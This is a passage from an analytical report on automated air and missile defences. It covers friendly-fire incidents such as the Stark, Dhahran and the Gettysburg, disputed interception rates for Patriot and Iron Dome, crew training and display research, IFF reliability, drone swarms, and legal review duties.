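Speed makes that last condition harder to meet. A Ukrainian officer cited by Bode and Watts said a Buk can engage six targets in 90 seconds, or one every 15 seconds. In automatic mode, a system that fast could fire at several aircraft before anyone understood the first mistake.

People also repeat mistakes. The Pantsir captain ordered his second shot one second after the reported miss, and a single Kuwaiti pilot may have shot down three jets. When crews share the same training and receive the same false warning, their errors will not be independent. But the Kuwaiti pilot's error was limited to that pilot, whereas a faulty software rule is present in every system that runs it. Software does have an advantage over training, because one correction can reach every battery. Somebody has to make that correction, however,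 and Patriot's engineers had not fully done so before 2003.

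## How well have automated defences protected people?

Air defences have destroyed many thousands of missiles, rockets and drones, and are known to have hit far fewer friendly or civilian aircraft. They have clearly saved lives, but it is hard to tell how many because most figures come from governments and manufacturers, which define success in different ways.

### Official figures from the Gulf and Israel

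In June 2026 Jasem Mohamed al-Budaiwi, head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, said that its members had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). That total leaves out the weapons that got through, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The United Arab Emirates published more detail, at least at first. In early March, the Emirati newspaper Aletihad reported that the country's defence ministry had detected 253 ballistic missiles. Defenders had destroyed 233, 18 had fallen into the sea, and two had landed in the country. The success rate is 92% if only destroyed missiles count and 99% if the 18 that fell into the sea also count, although some of those may have failed on their own. Defenders had also intercepted 1,359 of 1,440 drones, or 94%.

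Later counts can't be used for this calculation because, by 18 March, Aletihad was reporting only the number of weapons that the defenders had "engaged". *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) gives 433 ballistic missiles engaged by the end of March, and GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, reported 507 "intercepted" in early April. These figures appear to belong to one running total, so "intercepted" may mean only that the defenders fired. Emarat Al Youm's report of an attack in May, *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026), uses an Arabic verb that means "dealt with". The ministry said that day that its defences had dealt with 19 missiles and drones, and that the attack had injured three people.

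The death toll is better evidence of how well the defences protected people. By early April, attacks with more than 2,700 missiles and drones had killed 13 people in the UAE and injured 217, according to GDN Online. Without any interceptions, that many weapons would almost certainly have killed more people.

Israeli figures also depend on who gives them and when. Yuval Steinitz, chairman of Rafael, the state-owned company that makes Iron Dome, claimed 98 or 99% success against rockets from Hamas and Hezbollah (Scheer, 2026, *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says*). He said the two groups had fired some 40,000 rockets since October 2023. The percentage cannot apply to all of them, because Iron Dome ignores rockets heading for open ground.

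Steinitz also said that Iran had fired about 1,500 ballistic missiles at Israel and that defenders had failed to intercept "only several dozens". Other official figures imply that they missed more. During the war of June 2025, officials claimed to be intercepting 90 to 95% of Iran's missiles, but after the ceasefire they put the rate at 86%, according to Israel Hayom's *Did Iran find a way to overcome Israel's missile shield?* (2025). For the 2026 war, The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* quotes an analyst who gave the military's figure as about 92% up to 27 March and called the published data fragmentary. Even at 92%, defenders would have failed to intercept 120 of 1,500 missiles.

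A success rate of 86% can still prevent a great deal of harm. Iran's attacks killed 28 civilians in Israel in June 2025, and the Israeli defence ministry estimated that interceptions had prevented more than $15 billion in property damage, according to FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025). Janes reported that the ministry claimed to have stopped 99% of the drones. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, also judged the defence a success, though a strained one.

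Interception rates also count every missile equally, so a cluster warhead that gets through is a single miss even though it can scatter bomblets over a wide area. Ari Cicurel of JINSA, a Washington think tank that studies Israeli security, told Fox News that the rates "only tell part of the story", partly because Iran had used cluster munitions to achieve more hits.

### What independent analysts found

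Israel's military claimed to have intercepted 99% of the missiles and drones that Iran launched in April 2024. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) estimates an interception rate of 80 to 85% for the ballistic missiles in that attack and another in October 2024.

In April, Iran launched between 110 and 130 ballistic missiles, but American officials said about half of them failed on the way. Press reports described nine or ten hits from the 50 to 70 that still threatened Israel, so the defences stopped 80 to 87% of those. The official figure, that 97% of the weapons never reached Israel, also counts every drone and every missile that failed. Military aircraft from five countries shot down nearly all the drones, so pilots accounted for much of that figure.

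For the October attack, Fetter and Wright used a video filmed from Jordan to estimate that 50 to 65 missiles threatened the Tel Aviv area. At least nine or ten landed there, which means the defences stopped at most 80 to 86%. Individual interceptors were probably less reliable than this. If defenders fired two at each missile and each had an independent chance *p* of hitting, both would miss with probability (1 − *p*)², so an overall rate of 80 to 85% would mean that *p* was about 55 to 60%.

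Fetter and Wright left out the missiles aimed at Nevatim, a desert air base where at least 32 landed. They thought the defenders might have let these through to save interceptors for populated areas. Counting them as failures would make the defence look much worse, but leaving them out relies on a guess about the defenders' intentions.

*A Firstful of Interceptors*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, separately counted 180 missiles in the October attack that survived launch and 165 that survived the middle of their flight, which is mostly above the atmosphere. Interceptors therefore stopped at most 15 missiles, or about 8%, at that stage. This does not contradict Fetter and Wright, because other interceptors could still hit the remaining missiles lower down.

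Two longer-range Israeli systems, Arrow-2 and Arrow-3, made most of these interceptions. Fetter and Wright say Iron Dome cannot intercept ballistic missiles, so the dispute over its record is separate. Theodore Postol, the physicist who had criticised the rules for Patriot in Iraq, put Iron Dome's success rate below 5%, according to The Forward's *MIT Expert Says Israel’s Much-Vaunted Iron Dome Only 5% Effective*. He relied on photographs, videos and insurance claims, and credited Israel's low casualties to shelters, warnings and the small size of the rockets. His figure is far below every official one, but he was right that low casualties do not prove a high interception rate, since people in shelters usually survive whether or not the rockets are intercepted.

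### The Stark and the cost of not firing

In January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that this was the gun's first use in the Red Sea conflict. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in about five seconds.

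The frigate Stark also had a Phalanx when an Iraqi fighter attacked it in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987. According to the formal investigation released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the crew tracked the aircraft and assumed it would fly past. At 9.03 p.m. an operator asked to warn it by radio, and the officer in charge said "No, wait". The aircraft turned towards the ship two minutes later, but nobody in the control room noticed. Its pilot fired one Exocet anti-ship missile at 9.07 and another at 9.08. Both hit the ship at about 9.09, killing 37 sailors.

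The Stark never fired a weapon. Its Phalanx gun was on stand-by throughout, and its assigned operator had gone to the toilet. The captain said he had kept the gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Associated Press' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*.

Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but this is uncertain because the gun had a wiring fault that made it fail one test intermittently, and the crew had not fired it for eight weeks. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* adds that the missiles may have approached along the edge of the gun's blind zone, in which case the ship would also have had to turn.

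Even without automatic mode, a prepared crew could have done much more. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi fighter approached the destroyer Coontz, the destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, and loaded a missile. The fighter never turned towards the ship.

False alarms and the fear of a mistaken shot both contributed to the Stark's failure to defend itself. An operator had turned off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and commanders worried about shooting down a friendly one. After the attack, revised rules stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Fourteen months later the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Together the cases show that reducing either the risk of being hit or the risk of a mistaken shot can increase the other,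 though neither case shows how cautious a captain should be in general.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

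When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it should appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and continued tracking it.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, but its registers held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth counted, based on GAO's figures.

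The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second:

**3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds**

GAO gives the resulting shift in the range gate as 687 metres, which assumes that the Scud travels at 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere the report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Either shift is well beyond the limit of about 137 metres, which was passed after roughly 20 hours and put the target outside the gate.

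The failure was avoidable. Data recorders on Israeli Patriots had shown the gate drifting after eight hours of running, and the American project office received this data on 11 February. American commanders had decided against recorders, fearing they might shut the system down. The project office corrected the software within days and warned crews about "very long run times", but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

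The system never tracked the Scud, so an operator with a veto would have had no engagement to approve or stop. Even if the clock had been correct, an interceptor might have missed, since analysts still dispute how well Patriot performed in that war.

### Debris and gun accidents

A successful interception can still cause damage on the ground. Early in the 2026 war, the UAE's defence ministry said that falling debris had caused minor and moderate material damage, according to *UAE intercepts 165 ballistic missiles, 541 drones*. The ministry blamed all three deaths and 58 injuries by then on 35 drones that had got through. On those figures, the debris did far less harm than those drones.

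Nobody has published a similar breakdown for Iran's October 2024 attack on Israel. Fetter and Wright asked the Israeli tax authority how much of the damage came from debris, but could not obtain details of the roughly 2,500 insurance claims, worth about $50 million. Janes reported that Israeli forces have also fired Iron Dome at debris from interceptions at higher altitudes, so they evidently consider some of it dangerous.

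On the day of the Dhahran attack, the American battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions when an Iraqi anti-ship missile approached. Flares and chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives radar a false target, confused the missile, and it passed close behind the ship. The British destroyer Gloucester then shot it down, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. This counts as an interception, although the missile had apparently already missed.

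Later that afternoon, the crew of another British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned that a missile was probably coming, so the Missouri launched more chaff. The frigate Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and sprayed the Missouri with 20-millimetre fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The false alarm was a human error, but it led to friendly fire because the gun was in automatic mode.

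On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a practice target for the ship's Phalanx gun at 340 knots. Both airmen ejected, and the Yugiri's crew rescued them. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that early accounts blamed a mechanical failure. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), a Japanese inquiry instead found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had missed the mistake. An aircraft has almost the same speed and heading as the target it tows, so the gun could hardly distinguish them by its usual criteria.

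### Should the law encourage these defences?

In *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) argue that the laws of war should encourage systems like Iron Dome because they save civilians. They want the law to treat such systems as civil defence rather than as weapons or military targets. They also warn that a ban on all autonomous weapons would discourage states from developing these defences.

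Their evidence comes from three conflicts between Israel and Hamas. Israel had not yet deployed Iron Dome in the first.

| | 2008–09 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Projectiles fired at Israel per day | 30 | 188 | 90 |
| Hits on populated areas per day | 9 | 7.25 | 4.5 |
| Projectiles per Israeli civilian killed | 220 | 301 | 2,250 |
| Interceptions, as a share of projectiles engaged | – | 84% | 91% in the first part |

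Hamas fired far more projectiles in the later conflicts, but fewer landed in populated areas. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg add that protection at home gave Israeli leaders more freedom to delay or avoid a ground invasion, which could also spare Palestinians. Fetter and Wright quote an analyst who similarly said that serious damage in Israel in 2024 would probably have led to heavier retaliation against Iran.

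Richemond-Barak and Feinberg accept that the defence has side effects. They think it encouraged Hamas to fire larger salvos, build longer-range rockets and dig tunnels into Israel. They call this a paradox, because a system that protects civilians from unlawful attacks may provoke more such attacks. They still prefer more attacks that mostly fail to fewer attacks that kill more people.

The last column of the table exaggerates the improvement. At 90 projectiles a day for about 50 days, Hamas fired roughly 4,500, so a figure of 2,250 per death implies two deaths. But the article says mortars killed five more civilians. Counting all seven gives about 640 projectiles per death, still nearly three times the figure for 2008–09. With so few deaths, one unlucky hit would change the result considerably. Rockets were also less accurate in 2014, for reasons unrelated to interception.

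The evidence that Iron Dome has protected Palestinians is weaker still. Civilian deaths in Gaza rose from about 17 a day before Iron Dome to about 24 a day afterwards, which Richemond-Barak and Feinberg attribute largely to ground fighting. They prefer to count deaths per rocket fired, but that figure can fall just because Hamas fires more rockets.

Their central claim is still persuasive for unguided rockets. A country under rocket fire has a strong humanitarian reason to own Iron Dome, and a law that discouraged owning it would probably lead to more deaths. But they explicitly leave out the Phalanx, because it protects a ship rather than a town, and ordinary air defences, because these can shoot down aircraft and kill their crews. Their argument therefore does not cover the systems most likely to hit an airliner.

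Iron Dome's success against rockets does not show how well automated defences identify aircraft, because a rocket's path is much easier to predict than a pilot's intentions. A system could stop every rocket fired at a town for ten years and still be poor at recognising airliners. Drones make identification harder because they can manoeuvre and some fly as fast as light aircraft. The Gulf states' defenders faced thousands of drones in 2026, often with friendly aircraft in the same sky.

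### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Interception totals show how often defenders hit real threats. An error rate for harmless aircraft needs different figures, and armed forces rarely publish them.

The most basic figure is the number of hours that systems spend in automatic mode with aircraft nearby. Suppose a battery operates this way for 1,000 hours and never fires at an aircraft. If the chance of a wrong shot in any one hour is *p*, the chance of no wrong shots in 1,000 hours is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.003. The record therefore cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a wrong shot about every 333 hours, or roughly every two weeks of continuous use. A thousand hours over empty ocean would be even weaker evidence of how safe a battery is beside an airport.

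Near misses would help because they are more common than shootdowns. In a near miss, the system labels a harmless aircraft as a threat, but someone corrects the label or the aircraft leaves in time. Counting near misses could reveal a bad labelling rule before it led to a death. Analysts would also need to count the harmless aircraft that the system labelled correctly.

Records of aborted engagements would show how much of a system's safety comes from its crew. Suppose one system starts 20 wrong engagements and its crew stops 19, while another starts one and its crew misses it. Both have one shootdown on their public record, but the first relies on an alert crew to correct a dangerous computer, and the second may have a much better computer. An army that looked only at shootdowns might reduce the first crew's role and cause many more shootdowns.

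Some of these figures may not exist even in classified records. Patriot had no built-in recorder in 1991, and Riggs reported that none of the recorders worked in the battalion that shot down the Navy F/A-18 in 2003. The known total for Patriot in the 2003 war, two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, is unusually complete, but it excludes wrong engagements that crews stopped before launch.

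## What makes mistaken engagements less likely?

Armed forces have responded to mistaken engagements with new displays, retraining, better IFF and tighter rules on firing. They do not publish error rates, so nobody can show directly that any of these remedies works. The available evidence comes from simulators, weapons tests and later accidents.

### Showing crews what the computer knows

The computer on the Vincennes tracked the airliner's climb correctly, but the ship's displays made the climb hard to see. After the shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a new display from this programme and an experiment with it.

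Researchers had already watched experienced officers handle simulated missions with existing displays. The officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and mixed up whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some stuck to their first judgement of a track regardless of new information. The crew of the Vincennes made much the same mistakes, which suggests that they were not unusually incompetent.

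The new display plotted each aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its path. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The designers wanted to leave as many decisions as possible to the officers.

Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with a slightly earlier version of this display and two without it. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which many ambiguous tracks appeared in a short time. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time asking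 each other for basic data.

The researchers did not measure mistaken engagements, which matters because faster defensive action helps against a missile but could be disastrous against an airliner. Teams with the display did not warn more aircraft or point fire-control radars at more of them, so the display probably did not make them more aggressive in general. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but that is only their opinion, and they spent more time looking at other panels.

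A display like this costs no reaction time and may save some.

The same programme also developed training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) reported that the training and the display had each improved performance separately, and described a plan to test them together. The training took about five and a half hours. Teams practised a scenario, then reviewed how well they had shared information and supported one another. The Navy therefore had a method for teaching crews to back each other up 25 years before investigators found this skill lacking on the Gettysburg.

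### What the Army changed on Patriot

The Army's main problem in 2003 was that crews trusted a wrong classification. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change afterwards was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire.

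Questioning the computer takes seconds. The slower safeguard, Air Force approval for every Patriot shot, was still in force in 2017.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported in 2013 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had found in two earlier rounds of testing. The Army had weakened the unit in the latest test by transferring many of its experienced operators beforehand, but the unit may still have been fairly typical. Hawley complains that routine Army postings regularly move operators on before they become proficient.

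DOT&E also recommended that the Army test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. Such exercises would have directly tested whether crews could now tell friendly aircraft from missiles. Ten years after the shootdowns, the Army had still not fully addressed this recommendation.

Another planned remedy was MEADS, a new system that the Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to develop into by about 2015. Its radars would have covered every direction, and it would have had better links to other air defences. Both would have helped a battery cut off from wider information about the airspace, like the one that shot down the Tornado. The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS. The Army later developed a different network, IBCS, to connect Patriot with other radars, and declared it ready for initial use in 2023.

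### Better IFF can make silence more dangerous

Because Mode 5 makes a missing IFF reply stronger evidence of a threat, an unnoticed fault in the equipment becomes more dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles approach a ship over several months. If 5% of the friendly aircraft fail to answer, the crew sees 50 silent friendly aircraft and 10 missiles, so one in six silent tracks is a missile. If better equipment cuts the failure rate to 1%, the number of silent friendly aircraft falls to 10, and half of the silent tracks are missiles. Forty fewer aircraft are then at risk. But if the ship's own receiver breaks without anyone noticing, every friendly aircraft goes silent, and a crew used to the better equipment may be quicker to fire.

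The people on watch on the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing. Crews therefore need a way to tell whether it is working. They could regularly query an aircraft they already know is friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. Doing this before an attack would not reduce the time they have to react.

### Limits and second opinions

Limits on automatic fire protect aircraft that have been misidentified. Aegis crews can set separate rules for firing automatically, sending IFF queries in a chosen area, identifying tracks and removing false tracks from the display, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

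The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Unlike the 2003 rules, the corridors would have to restrict fire regardless of how the computer labels a track. But an enemy missile flying through a corridor would also escape automatic fire. Nobody has measured how many mistakes such limits prevent.

A second source of identification has to be independent of the first, and another battery of the same type may not be. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.

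A second opinion also takes time. In the earlier example of a ship that wants time for a second shot, the crew could make a 20-second radio call when facing the slow missile but not the fast one. The best evidence that waiting can help is Riggs's account of the Patriot crew that checked a missile symbol in 2003 and held fire.

### Was the Navy's way safer than the Army's?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, compared the two services in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He considered the Navy's use of Aegis the better model because its crews used automation to carry out the captain's intentions rather than simply deferring to it. CSET describes a similar contrast between two systems with comparable automatic functions.

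| | Navy with Aegis | Army with Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Several sailors help to identify a track, even when automatic functions are on | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default |
| Attitude to equipment | Training material warns that it may fail | Crews learned to trust it |
| Main emphasis in training | The sailor's own responsibility | Routine drills |

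However, CSET concludes that both approaches carry risks, and does not say that the Navy's was safer. It points out that the Vincennes shot down an airliner under the Navy's approach.

Some of CSET's evidence for the Navy's caution also shows the limits of that caution. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might be faulty and told crews to get as many air units as possible to check a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." That instruction could lead a crew to fire on a friendly jet with a broken transponder, even if they had good reason to distrust IFF.

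CSET published its comparison in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. Investigators found over-reliance on the ship's technology and an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the data link were working properly, according to Air Force Times. The crew, though part of the Navy, showed the misplaced trust that the comparison associates with the Army.

The Gettysburg's failure does not prove that the two services were equally careless. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and that shootdown, which is the only publicly known case in the campaign of an American warship shooting down a friendly crewed aircraft. Patriot, by contrast, hit two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements in 2003. But the number of Houthi attempts is not the number of times Aegis fired, and the Navy had more than a year to learn from the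 campaign, while Patriot crews had about a month in Iraq.

The Navy's approach was probably safer in 2003, mainly because people had more ways to limit the automation and more of them could question a track. It gave much less protection when those people had wrong information about their equipment.

### The Navy's repairs after the Gettysburg

Besides spending more than $55 million on repairs to Aegis, the Navy began 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation, officials told TWZ. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center leads the initiatives.

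These measures address the right failures, but the Navy has published no evidence that they worked. In December 2025, officials said the software repairs were still under way. One senior official told reporters he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen. The Navy's spending shows that it took the faults seriously, but not how often IFF now fails or whether a crew would notice a failure.

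A useful test would be to disable IFF without warning during an exercise and count how many crews fire on a friendly track. Running the test before and after training would show whether the initiatives made a difference.

More courses may not solve the shortage of joint practice. The Gettysburg and the carrier were apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea during the deployment. A member of the strike group complained that a joint exercise had lasted only two days and left no chance to try again when something went wrong. Longer exercises would not slow anyone's reaction to a missile, but they would keep ships away from other duties, and Breaking Defense reported that the navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea.

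Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, admitted that he had not properly assessed "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. His admission suggests a cheaper remedy, in which someone above the ship's captain adds up the known faults in radar, IFF and data links before a night of operations and restricts the ship's authority to fire if there are too many.

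### Faults that begin years before a battle

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces many military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. In the waterfall method, officials write the requirements, a contractor then designs and builds the software, and operators try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs so much that known faults often remain.

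Aegis is Ding's clearest example. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served on warships with earlier systems and knew how hard this was to work out in combat. He recalls screaming at his boss about it. RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy's representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours. More than a decade later, the crew of the Vincennes had to compare height readings in their heads to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

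This account relies partly on the memory of a man whose advice RCA rejected, and a better display might not have saved the airliner. But the display lacked a specific feature that someone with experience had asked for, and TADMUS later built something very similar.

Patriot had similar problems. Hawley told Ding that an insect could land on one early interface and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already spent so much money. Known faults in IFF also went uncorrected.

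Ding contrasts these cases with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops programs in short cycles with regular feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the number of flights strained its flight-planning software, and engineers worked with users to make several repairs within 12 hours. This shows that quick feedback can help engineers correct faults, but a flight-planning tool in a 17-day operation is weak evidence about weapons, as Ding partly acknowledges.

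Ding's broader claim that the waterfall method causes more accidents is harder to establish. The American military has bought much of its software this way, including systems that have never shot down a friendly aircraft. A proper test would compare accident rates for similar systems built by different methods. Ding also doubts that more experienced Patriot crews could have reduced the risk much. That seems too pessimistic, because one crew in 2003 did question a false missile symbol.

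His narrower finding, that late feedback left particular faults in place, is well supported. Earlier feedback makes development longer and more expensive, but it doesn't slow reactions in battle.

Frequent updates create a different danger if crews do not know what has changed. CSET describes how Boeing introduced new flight-control software on the 737 Max without explaining it adequately to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An air defence crew could likewise keep compensating for a fault that an update had removed, or fail to notice a new one.

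Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying military AI before the government awards a contract. This would make contractors reveal their design choices early and help officials judge where a system is most likely to fail. But the certificate would soon be out of date if it weren't renewed after updates to the system.

### Can training rescue an impossible job?

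Bode and Watts call training "not a panacea" and write that air defence operators are "unintentionally, set up to fail". On this view, teaching an operator to question the machine achieves little if the operator has six seconds and no other source of information.

Hawley largely agrees, although he spent much of his career trying to improve Patriot crews. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says nobody ever defined the term clearly, and officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

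*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, describes a radiation therapy machine that often stopped with meaningless error messages. There were so many that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When real faults occurred, they pressed it again and gave patients overdoses. A missile crew that approves one correct recommendation after another could fall into the same habit.

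Hawley still supports highly automated defences where they are needed, such as against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He warns that operators who interfere too much with the system during such an attack could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

How much training can help depends on how much time the crew has. A crew with a minute can learn to query a track, compare it with a flight plan or abort a missile in flight. The critics are right about a crew with only a few seconds, whose commander has to rely on limits set in advance because more training would not give the crew time to think.

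### When drones arrive in large numbers

Many attack drones fly slowly enough to give a crew plenty of time if only a few arrive. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. If 50 drones arrive together and one officer must approve every shot, the officer has an average of four seconds for each. Commanders then have a strong reason to automate or to let officers approve whole groups of targets at once.

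Some of the newest defences are already in use. Ukraine has sent large numbers of interceptor drones against Russian attack drones. A pilot usually steers each one by video, and some models can guide themselves during the final approach. In 2023 the British Army bought a computerised rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. The soldier chooses a drone and squeezes the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when it predicts a hit.

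Other products are further from routine service. In 2024 the American company Allen Control Systems demonstrated Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun turret that finds and aims at drones. A successful demonstration shows that the turret can hit drones under test conditions, but gives little evidence of how well it would recognise a friendly drone in a crowded sky.

Limits on where, when and at what height a weapon can fire should still work well during large drone attacks, because a commander sets them once for all targets. For example, they could allow a short-range gun to fire automatically only at low objects near a power station while the airspace is closed. Airliners at cruising height would also be out of the gun's range. Approving each target individually and checking by telephone are much harder to keep up, since each new drone adds to the work.

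Better displays can help if they group tracks and draw attention to the doubtful ones, because an operator would take too long to check 50 separate panels. Identification friend or foe (IFF) will help only if friendly drones carry transponders, and many small, cheap ones may not. A force that launches hundreds of interceptor drones without transponders could fill its own radar screens with friendly drones it can't identify.

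One advantage of interceptor drones over missiles and guns is that their cameras can give the pilot a second look at the target shortly before impact and a chance to turn the drone away. The pilot loses this chance if jamming cuts the video and the drone continues by itself.

The design that President Donald Trump announced in May 2025 for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, included interceptors in space. He said the shield would be fully operational before the end of his term. These interceptors would attack missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning. A long-range missile's engines typically burn for three to five minutes. Hawley cites an American law that barred funding for systems that could open fire at this stage without "affirmative human decision". Under such a rule, someone would have to decide within those few minutes whether a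 rocket was an attack, a test or a satellite launch.

There is little ordinary air traffic at the edge of space for a defence system to mistake for a threat. But Golden Dome is also supposed to include defences closer to the ground, where Patriot's automatic mode, borrowed from Safeguard, had problems. Over the United States, these defences would operate among thousands of airliners.

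## Have states made the assessment campaigners asked for?

No state appears to have published such an assessment. Several governments have described parts of how they control their automatic defences, and inquiries after accidents have revealed much more. Armed forces may have assessed the risk carefully in secret.

### What the law already requires

Two duties in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, are the closest to the assessment campaigners requested in 2015. The first is in Article 36, which gave the campaign group its name. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at military targets, and whether any treaty bans it. To answer the second question for an automatic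 defence, they should ask what the system might mistake for a missile.

The article binds only states that have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. In September 2026, Turkey told UN talks on autonomous weapons that each state should conduct legal reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", according to a UN transcript.

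The duty also covers only new weapons. Britain first fitted the Phalanx to its ships in 1982, before it ratified the protocol in 1998. A later upgrade may count as a new weapon, especially if it changes how the system selects targets, but each state decides that for itself. The article does not require states to publish their reviews, and they seldom do.

The second duty applies to each attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. *Target Selection by Machines*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, shows that this duty concerns the specific object being attacked. The Danish military manual extends it to anything that could clarify the nature of the particular object, and the American manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target. Appeal judges in the war crimes case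 against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object. But the duty only requires feasible checks, so a crew with six seconds can meet it while checking very little.

Neither duty does much to prevent friendly fire. The laws of war protect civilians, such as the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, but do little to protect a force's own pilots from its mistakes. A lawyer could therefore approve Patriot without asking how often it misidentifies an allied jet as a missile, so a risk assessment would have to cover more than a legal review does.

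### The American directive

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is probably the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. The 2012 text required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not define "appropriate". It also called for realistic testing. Senior Pentagon officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they entered service.

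Supervised defences do not need that senior approval if they protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle against what the directive calls time-critical or saturation attacks. They still need testing and legal review. The exemption mainly removes a second check by people outside the programme.

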